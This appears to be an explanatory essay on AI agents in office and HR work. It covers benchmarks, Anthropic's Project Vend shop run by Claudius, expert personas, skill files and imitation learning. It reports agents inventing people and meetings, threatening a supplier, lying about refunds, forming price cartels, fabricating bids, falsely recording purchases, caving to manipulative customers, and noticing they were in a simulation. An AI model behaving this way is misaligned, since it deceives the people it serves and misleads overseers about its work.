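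Recent office tests suggest that general progress helps. If Epoch used the same tasks and grading in both rounds, the best Claude model's score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. But OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%, so a newer version doesn't guarantee better office work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes another test, in which agents had to handle changing duties and follow a company's rules through a nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, so the best current model is clearly much more capable than the typical one. We can't compare these figures directly with the 35% on Trainee-Bench or the low scores on AlphaEval's HR tasks, because the tests differ.

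The remaining mistakes may also be of a different kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He notes that his definition excludes most actual jobs because it leaves out dealing with other people. He thinks the model's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder for an employer to notice.

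I expect better general models to fix the misread maps and wrong distances fairly soon, since those tasks have checkable answers. I'm less sure about the unusable replies, because an agent that can work alone for longer collects more material that its colleagues haven't seen. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the two models with the highest failure rates also used their tools for the most rounds before replying. Developers could train models to explain themselves better, but they would have to reward replies for being clear to someone who hasn't seen the work, as well as for being correct.

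A company's unwritten rules will be new to even a much better model on its first day. It could learn them as a good trainee does, by identifying what information is missing and asking the right person for it. In Trainee-Bench, an agent could get the handbook by sending one message, but it had to ask a second question to get the maps.

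## An AI shopkeeper before and after it was given procedures

An employer can also write down what an agent should check and require the check every time. Anthropic and Andon Labs arrived at this approach by trial and error in Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In early 2025 they had an agent called Claudius run the shop, and it lost money, largely because it gave customers almost anything they asked for. The shop was making a profit by the end of the year, but its model, tools and instructions had all changed.

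Most of what we know about the shop comes from Anthropic, which makes the model, and the lab that built the software. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to trick Claudius for fun, so it got far more odd requests than an ordinary office shop would.

### The first month

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the first phase, includes part of the role prompt. Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part includes no instructions for setting prices or answering customers who want a discount.

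Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also email wholesalers, but the emails went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also adapted to its customers. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, it began to sell what it called "specialty metal items". When another employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It turned down requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances.

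Claudius also lost the most money on the metal cubes. It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. The steepest drop in Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value came when Claudius bought many of them. Customers also talked it into providing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. For a time, it asked customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist.

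Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3 for Coke Zero even though the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free, and it kept that price after a customer pointed this out.

Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, so the discount lowered the average price by almost 25%. On a snack that costs the shop $2.25 and normally sells for $3, that removes the entire profit. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

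### Why a helpful assistant makes a poor trader

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in to customers too easily because assistant training had rewarded the model for doing what people ask. Doing what people ask does little harm in most of an assistant's work, because the person asking is also the person the work is for. For example, someone who asks for a shorter letter should nearly always get one.

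A shop is different because the buyer and the seller want different prices. Suppose a cube is worth $v$ to the customer, costs the shop $c$ and sells for $p$. Then

$$\text{customer's gain}=v-p,\qquad \text{shop's gain}=p-c$$

The two gains add up to $v-c$ whatever the price is, so every dollar off the price moves from the shop to the customer. An agent that only tries to please the customer has a reason to keep lowering $p$, even below $c$. A trader has to know the cost and refuse any price below it, even if that disappoints a friendly customer.

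This explains the discounts and the free cubes well, and probably the abandoned plan too. The shopkeeper agreed to end the discounts when an employee criticised them, then agreed to give one when the next employee asked.

But Claudius also missed a sale that would have pleased both the customer and the shop. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Accepting would have earned the shop up to $85, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. That polite reply would pass in an ordinary chat, but an experienced seller would have ordered the drink right away. Inexperience explains this mistake better than a habit of agreeing does.

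Andon Labs saw the same behavior at its other vending machines. Its August 2025 report covers six language models and more than $14,000 in sales, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. They gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade them, so missing information can't be the main cause.

In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 started a happy hour with everything at $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 store credits for $1 each. When a customer ordered a thousand of them, it let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credits he was buying. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

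The lab found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped. The happy-hour agent could evidently tell that a $1 car was a bad deal when someone asked, but the customers had no reason to ask.

Agents also made things up to please people. A lab employee asked one agent, which ran on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model, who made sure prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team of four. When he asked for their names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no real names to give, then invented some. Almost all the deception Andon Labs found was of this type.

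### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

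Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it described a meeting where security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place, but Claudius gave employees this explanation and then went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how it ended. The role prompt told Claudius that it was a digital agent, but also that it owned a vending machine, and signing a contract in person suits an owner, as signing a lease suited Luna's role. The length of the job may have mattered too, because weeks of messages about suppliers and deliveries can weaken the effect of one line about being digital. Anthropic concludes only that models can be unpredictable over long stretches of work.

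### New tools and required checks

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better-equipped shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic neither trained the new models to be shopkeepers nor added special defences against manipulation. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a way to set itself reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links and collect the money before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases.

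The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Losing weeks largely disappeared, although Anthropic admitted, half-jokingly, that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, when customers requested a new product, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery time. Anthropic later prompted it to check both with its research tools before answering. Customers generally paid more and waited longer, but the prices and dates were realistic. Anthropic describes procedures as a kind of institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

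This instruction worked even though agents had ignored instructions not to give discounts. A likely reason is that looking up a price is part of helping the customer, whereas refusing a discount means denying the customer something they want. The check also adds the cost to the text the model reads just before it answers, which may otherwise contain only the customer's request for a cheap cube. A model that has just read that a cube costs $60 is probably much less likely to offer it for $40.

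The procedure also depended on the tools, because telling an agent to check its costs achieves little if it has no record of what it paid.

### The AI manager

Claudius also got a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Anthropic hoped this would, among other things, end the giveaways. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. It denied more than 100, so it must have approved roughly 800 or more.

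Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and refunds and credits can cost more than the discounts they replace. Suppose a shop that sells $10 items used to give 20 discounts of 25% and 5 full refunds a month, which cost it $100 in total. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost rises to $160. Anthropic has not published the actual amounts, but it thinks the business may have become profitable despite its manager.

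Cash's messages were enthusiastic. In one, it told Claudius to "Build the empire" and said they were $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 sales target, which is $63.55 too low given the sales figure in the same message. The two agents sometimes wrote to each other all night about "eternal transcendence", much as HurumoAI's agents had kept planning their off-site. Stricter prompts eventually stopped this.

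Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they tended to miss the same things. If Claudius accepts 20% of bad deals and a manager whose mistakes are independent accepts 20% of those, 4% get through. If the manager instead accepts every deal that Claudius accepts, the shop pays for two agents and 20% of bad deals still get through.

Another new agent, Clothius, was more useful because it had a job of its own. It designed and ordered branded T-shirts, hats and stress balls, many of which made a decent profit, and it left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

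### What the procedures didn't cover

A product engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between what the engineer paid and the agreed price. If onions rose to $0.90 a pound, the shop would owe $100. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

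Few human shopkeepers know this law. But an experienced trader would have asked why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions, especially without charging for the risk. Cash had looked up one supplier's prices and found a second supplier, much as the procedures required for new products, but this check didn't address whether the shop should make this type of deal.

When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius offered to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour. Someone told it that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius withdrew the offer and said it would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

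Claudius was no better at checking who had authority over the business. While the staff were choosing a name for the new CEO agent, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had become CEO, and the people running the project had to step in.

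Someone copied a lab employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent at one of Andon Labs' machines to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The sale failed because a person still had to approve the purchase. Andon Labs blames the software rather than the model, because the agents could see only the names of Slack users. Even a very suspicious model would have had trouble telling two identical names apart.

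Anthropic could write a rule for each of these cases afterwards, as Ratliff did when Jennifer mistook a greeting for a goodbye. By then employees had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below market value.

### Was it the model or the set-up?

The shop clearly improved, but the model and the set-up changed together. Let $Y_{ms}$ be the shop's profit with model $m$ and set-up $s$, where 0 stands for the first phase and 1 for the second. The total gain is

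$$Y_{11}-Y_{00}=(Y_{10}-Y_{00})+(Y_{01}-Y_{00})+I$$

The first bracket is the effect of the newer model alone, and the second is the effect of the new set-up alone. $I$ is the additional effect of combining them, for example if only the newer model follows a checklist reliably. Anthropic's results cover only the left-hand side. To measure the terms on the right, Anthropic would have to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and procedures, and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones.

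Other things changed as well. Employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to earn money on tungsten cubes.

Anthropic's explanation of the profit emphasises the procedures, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits new models and tools. Andon Labs has since attributed the profit to better models, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the lab.

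The August report describes an office, apparently Anthropic's, where two agents ran the business under a third, the CEO. The CEO already used Sonnet 4, but none of the lab's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, so a newer model and a manager were probably not enough.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives better evidence of how much the model matters, because it keeps the set-up fixed. Each model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018, Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, so changing only the model can nearly double the result. The lab hasn't published a comparison of different procedures with the same model, although controlled tests of written guidance make a similar comparison for other kinds of work.

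Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the older Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high in negotiations. Opus 4.8 did better when the lab lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum, possibly because its working memory then filled more slowly and it had to condense its history less often. If so, how well a model runs a shop can depend on how the software manages its memory.

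Some recent models have failed in the opposite way to Claudius. In the simulation, models are warned in their role prompt that only the final bank balance counts. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 lied about paying refunds and formed price cartels, and that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and finished with $11,182. Models may behave differently in a real shop, since Opus 4.8, at least, often recognised that it was in a simulation. Still, an employer can't safely correct an agent's generosity just by demanding profit, because the agent has to refuse foolish discounts and also pay the refunds that the shop owes.

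Better models don't guarantee a profit in an unfamiliar business either. In a 77-hour test that began on 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence of how these agents would do over a year.

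### Reporters as customers

In late 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. Stern (2025) described the trial for the newspaper in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. Claudius started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Within days, reporters had persuaded it to cut all prices to zero. It approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The console costs several times the $80 limit, so either the limit had changed or someone had made an exception.

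The three-week trial lost more than $1,000, according to *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025), although Stern's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. Futurism notes that this trial also had an AI chief executive. None of these accounts gives separate losses for the two set-ups, so it's unclear from the trial how much the new one helped.

If the shop failed, the reporters would get a good story and lose nothing. Their success suggests that the shop at Anthropic made a profit partly because its customers had mostly stopped trying to cheat. Customers in an ordinary office may behave more like Anthropic's did in the later months than like the reporters, but a shop open to the public will always get some customers like the reporters.

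A later agent dealt better with such customers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson saying that the office machine did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". Before a conference in June 2026, the lab had an agent called Vendo take supply orders from about 25 Fortune editors and reporters. One of them used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead with the names of senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it.

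Vendo had more trouble handling dozens of orders at once. It lost track of several, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived barely in time.

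## Expert personas, written guidance and practice: what closes the gap

Anthropic changed its shop's model, tools and procedures together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Controlled experiments can separate such effects by changing one thing at a time. Researchers have tested three common ways of making a model better at a role: telling it that it is an expert, giving it written guidance, and letting it practise. An expert persona mainly changes how the model writes and which details it mentions. Written guidance helps a lot when the model lacks a procedure or a local rule, but not when it lacks skill. Practice ought to build skill, but a model gets little usable feedback in HR.

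### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many role prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert, such as a recruiter with 20 years of experience. Marks and colleagues' account of models as simulators of characters gives some reason to expect this to work, since the training text contains a lot of expert writing that the prompt may lead the model to imitate. But calling the model an expert gives it no new facts or practice, so it can help only if the model already has useful knowledge that it would otherwise leave out.

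Most experiments have used questions with known answers. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave nine open models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, in subjects from law to geometry. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when its persona was matched fairly closely to each question, such as an expert in ancient history. But when Gemma-2-27B was given a very narrow expert persona, it got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many.

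Irrelevant details in the prompt also affected the models' accuracy. The researchers told the models, for instance, that their name was Gustavo or that their favourite colour was green, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is for the most harmful name or colour, so a typical one does less damage. But people who write role prompts like to add such details; Kyle's prompt at HurumoAI said that he liked to get up early.

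*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a less favourable result with six mostly small models. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. The answer is 35/36, because only a pair of ones totals less than 3. The model gave this answer with no persona, but with a maths expert persona it counted nine ways to roll less than 3.

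The same kind of prompt improved writing and refusals. When the researchers asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report, the model with a writing persona added a subject line and listed what it wanted feedback on. With a "safety monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of the manipulative requests on one test, up from 53.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions also teaches it tone, format and refusal, so a persona can strengthen these. They also suggest that the extra instructions interfere with recalling facts, but this is a guess. Models trained on another model's written reasoning improved at reasoning, coding and science with any persona, even an irrelevant one, so in those models the added text probably mattered more than the expertise.

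HR work rarely consists of questions with one right answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended tasks, which are closer to HR work. They collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist, and wrote a second version of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions and then continued the conversation with a simulated user. The table shows how much the role changed the scores of five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

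| Model | Expert depth | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

The added depth could be useful. One user wanted a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic forecasting method. After the researchers added "as a data scientist", its answer covered how to handle the small number of sepsis cases in the data and the risk that the standard treatment, giving a lot of fluid, can harm someone with a brain injury. The model must already have had this knowledge, and the role led it to use it. A language model graded the depth of the answers, but its grades agreed well with those of three people on a sample.

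The loss in the other column is harder to dispute, because a program checked whether each answer followed instructions such as using exactly eight sentences or ending with a given phrase. All eight models got worse. The largest drops were on instructions about the content of the answer, and longer answers did not explain them. This may help explain why Jennifer told Ratliff that the intern would mostly work with humans, which its prompt had forbidden. But a persona may do less harm when the instructions concern pay or confidentiality, which fit the role of HR manager much better than artificial requirements like sentence counts. An employer can easily check by deleting the sentence about 20 years of experience and running the same tests again.

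Experts give specific details, and a model that imitates them can make those details up. Ji and colleagues examined 321 answers in which the largest Qwen model, playing a role, had asserted details without support. About a third contained unsupported statistics, and a quarter named people or institutions. Personas increased unsupported details mainly by making answers longer and more detailed, since the increase disappeared after the researchers allowed for length. They also cite a December 2025 report co-written by Ethan Mollick, whose title sums up its result: *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*. The danger for an employer is that a persona makes advice sound more expert without making it more accurate, so mistakes are harder to notice.

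### Files that did not help

Written guidance can give a model facts it lacks. For example, many software projects include a context file, a page or two of advice for coding agents on how the project works, which conventions to follow and how to run the tests.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested context files on 17 real changes to three projects. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attempted the changes in three conditions: without the file, with the whole file in the prompt, and with reference pages they could open when needed. Hidden tests determined whether each of the 288 attempts succeeded.

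| Agent | No file | File in the prompt | Pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences are well within chance. To find out why the files made no difference, Khatri looked at attempts that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug. In another, the agent correctly identified which inputs the program should reject but connected the check wrongly. Reading the project's conventions would not have fixed either. Khatri then reran both agents, in all three conditions, on the two near misses that seemed most likely to depend on conventions. In these 36 additional attempts, the file never turned a failure into a success.

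Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. That fits the bug and the misconnected check, but another near miss is less clear. The software had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request had failed. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. But a colleague could have prevented it by saying "renew it early", so the agent also lacked information that a general project guide would be unlikely to include. Khatri leaves open whether a file written for the specific task would help.

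The experiment was also small. Khatri estimates that a test of this size would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, so it could have missed a modest effect from the files.

One warning did change how an agent worked. The file for one project included a note that its full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without it, and finished about ten minutes sooner. Only five tasks came from this project, so the result is tentative, but it is plausible because the agent couldn't easily have learned how slow the tests were without running them.

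### Files that did help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with a different kind of guidance, called "skills". A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with templates or small programs. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and opens the ones that seem relevant. The study paired 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours, with skills that people had written or selected. Across 18 combinations of model and software, the average success rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, and every combination improved.

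The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 12.6 in office work and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in the training text. That text includes a great deal of mathematics but may include very little about how a particular laboratory instrument records its data.

The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found another reason for caution: in three tasks, the skill contained a rule that the grading program enforced but the task description never mentioned. One task asked for a distance from an earthquake, calculated with a map projection. Three reasonable methods give 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, but the grader accepted only the middle answer,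 to within ten metres, and the skill specified the right projection. In another task, only the skill defined what counted as a flood.

Success in these three tasks rose by an average of 68.4 points, which accounts for 17% of the total gain in the data that Zhang and Long analysed. Without these tasks, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Zhang and Long treat the hidden rules as a flaw in the benchmark, and the rules are a flaw if the aim is to measure how well a skill teaches a method. For an employer, though, supplying hidden rules is one of the best uses of a skill file. A manager who asks how many people were late last month may have an unstated rule that five minutes doesn't count, and even a very capable agent wouldn't know that without being told.

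A simple formula shows how one set of files can do nothing and another a great deal. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate without guidance, $m$ the share of its failures that some missing fact or procedure would fix, $c$ the share of those facts that the file contains, and $u$ the chance that the agent applies what it reads. If the file does no harm, the gain is

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,m\,c\,u$$

An agent might succeed 60% of the time and apply guidance 80% of the time. If 10% of its failures come from missing facts and a general file covers 30% of those, the gain is about 1 percentage point, too small for Khatri's experiment to detect. If 60% of its failures come from missing procedures and a specific file covers 80% of those, the gain is about 15 points. These figures are illustrative, but an employer can estimate $m$, the share of failures caused by missing information, by adding the one fact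 that seemed to be missing from each failed case and running the case again.

### Writing guidance that works

Li and colleagues found that tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, respectively, while tasks with comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. The tasks with long documents may have been harder, so length may not explain the whole difference. But when the researchers read the records of runs in which a skill seemed to hurt, they found agents following a correct but very elaborate method when a simple one would have been enough. They recommend specifying in each skill when its method applies and including a simpler alternative.

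Agents were poor at writing their own guidance. When three of the combinations had to write skills before starting a task, they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. The agents sometimes didn't open what they had written, put effort into writing it that they needed for the task, or confidently wrote down something wrong. We would expect this if the files help by adding knowledge that the model doesn't have.

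Automatic methods can do better if they improve a file repeatedly. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts with a generic file and optimises it. An agent with the optimised files succeeded on 60.7% of attempts at the SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% with human-selected skills, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills it had written itself. The optimised files fall between guidance and practice, because the lessons end up in a document and the model stays the same. But SkillsBench has a program that marks every answer, and an HR department would need another way to tell whether a new version of its file was better.

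Testing a file only a few times can mislead an employer. Suppose an agent handles a task correctly 70% of the time whether or not it has the file. There is about a one-in-three chance that it succeeds in all three of three trials without the file ($0.7^3\approx 0.34$), which would make the file look useless or even harmful. Zhang and Long found this effect in the SkillsBench data. They selected combinations of agent and task in which skills appeared to lower scores by an average of 55.6 points. In held-out trials of the same combinations, the average drop was only 6.9 points.

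A company's own rules are the strongest case for written guidance. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, argues that models learn the habits of public software projects from their training text but can't learn a company's private ones from any amount of public text. This may help explain Khatri's result, since those three projects were public. Bakal's employer, Yahoo, gave its agents 87 skills about its internal procedures, and 67 engineers who answered a survey estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is fairly weak evidence, because the survey measured what engineers thought of the system Bakal had designed, not whether the agents completed more tasks.

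### Which HR tasks guidance should help

The SkillsBench result should carry over best to HR tasks with a definite procedure and a checkable answer, such as working out which service date applies after a merger, calculating final pay, or checking that a personnel file is complete. The model can do the arithmetic but lacks the firm's rules, which a page of instructions can supply.

Khatri's result is the better guide to judgements about people. The agents in AlphaEval had trouble inferring leadership potential from a résumé, although the training text is full of advice about leadership. More advice would probably help them as little as a style guide helped an agent with a bug in its code. A few of the company's past decisions, with the reasons for them, might help more by showing how it weighs one quality against another, though neither experiment tested this.

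In a conversation, the other person may push against the guidance, a difficulty that neither experiment included. This pressure lowers $u$ in the formula, as when Jennifer made an offer that it had identified as above the range. Required steps like Claudius's price checks may work better under such pressure, so an HR agent could be made to look up the pay band before it mentions money.

### Copying an expert and practising

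A model can learn a job by copying experts, learning to predict what they did in recorded cases. Pretraining on transcripts is copying, and so was Anna's extra training on PSG's interviews. A model can also learn by practising, where it acts and someone or something corrects what it did.

A model trained to copy recordings of experts learns from the situations that experts get into, but when it starts work, its own mistakes can put it in different ones. For example, a good interviewer seldom leaves an applicant confused about which job they are discussing, so the recordings contain few examples of how to clear up that confusion. A model that causes this confusion is therefore more likely to make another mistake, which may lead to an even less familiar situation.

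Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a job has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). Let $J$ be the learner's expected total cost and $J^*$ the expert's. If the copier departs from the expert's choice with probability $e$ per step, averaged over the situations that the expert meets, then

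$$J\le J^*+eT^2$$

The square arises because the copier can go wrong at any of $T$ steps, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the corresponding result for a learner that has trained on its own situations. Now $e$ is its error rate in the situations that it gets itself into. Suppose also that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

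$$J\le J^*+u\,eT$$

In an interview with 20 steps and an error rate of 1% ($T=20$, $e=0.01$), the copier does worse than the expert by at most the equivalent of $0.01\times 20^2=4$ ruined steps on average. If the expert could recover from any mistake by losing one step ($u=1$), the equivalent limit for the other learner is $0.01\times 20=0.2$ steps.

Both numbers are upper limits, and a copier may make far fewer than 4 mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, so one wrong item leads to more. With the same error rate and length, the formula for this example gives about 1.9 expected mistakes. In a job where mistakes don't lead to others, the copier would be expected to make 0.2.

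The comparison also assumes a 1% error rate in both cases, but the two rates apply to different situations. A learner's own situations include those created by its mistakes, and reaching 1% there may take much more training. The value of $u$ can also be large. If an interviewer makes a job offer that the company has to withdraw, an expert who takes over can't undo it in one step. With $u=10$, the limit rises from 0.2 to 2.

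Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, which trains a learner on the situations its own actions lead to. The learner starts by copying recorded examples. It then does the job itself while an expert notes what the right action would have been at each point. The next version learns from the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. DAgger did better than earlier methods on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. In HR, a recruiter would listen to the agent's calls, including the one in which it mistook a greeting for a goodbye, and write down what it should have said.

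Later theory is more favourable to copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the copier's shortfall against the expert need not grow with the square of the task's length if the copier learns by making the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible, which is also how pretraining works. For consistent experts, the result requires the copier to use one set of rules for all steps and to be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. When the expert's choices vary from one occasion to the next, as a human interviewer's do, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the length unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

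So the formulas don't show that copying must fail in long jobs. Foster and colleagues say that practice may have benefits that current theory is too coarse to explain. For a general-purpose model, the trouble may start earlier, because all these results assume complete records of an expert at work, and its training text rarely contains them. Anna had records of its exact task. Its calls were also short, and its guide gave it an obvious way to recover from a mistake, so copying had a good chance of working.

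A model trained to imitate people also learns their faults, as the model trained on students' requirements interviews did. To do better than its examples, a model has to learn from results.

### An interviewer that learns which question to ask

In *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026) trained a system through trial and error to choose interview questions, aiming to help people who undersell themselves. They cite LinkedIn's figure that American women list 11% fewer skills than men in similar jobs with similar experience. A question might bring out a skill that the person never mentioned, which rewriting a modest profile in a bolder style can't do.

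A selector reads the conversation and picks the next question from a list that people wrote in advance. A scorer reads the same conversation and estimates the probability $f$ that the person has a particular skill. During training, the scorer sees the correct answer and adjusts its estimate. The researchers decided against training the selector by rewarding it when the final estimate is right, because it would get only one signal at the end of each interview, with no sign of which question had helped.

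They reward each question for making the scorer more certain. For every candidate question, the software simulates the next few answers and computes

$$Z=2\,|f-0.5|$$

If the scorer still can't tell whether the person has the skill, $f$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0. If $f$ moves to 0.9 or 0.1, the reward is 0.8. This is close to the rule for valuing questions in the hair salon example. The reward depends on how confident the scorer is, not on whether it is right, so it works only as well as the scorer does.

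In the test, the system had to identify which simulated people had leadership skill, as 20% of them did. It read each person's self-description, asked two questions, and classified 93.7% of the people correctly. Always answering no would have been correct for 80%. The researchers then corrected the scorer so that its errors were nearly unrelated to personality traits such as extroversion, and accuracy rose to 100%.

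The perfect score reflects the simulation more than interviewing ability. A language model trained on profiles from a networking site played the applicants, and they were always truthful. Unlike an ordinary interviewer, the software asked a question by adding a skill to the person's profile and having the language model write a new self-description. The accuracy figure also measures the selector and the scorer together, so it doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed. The experiment does show that a program can learn to choose questions for a purpose when someone gives it a score for each question.

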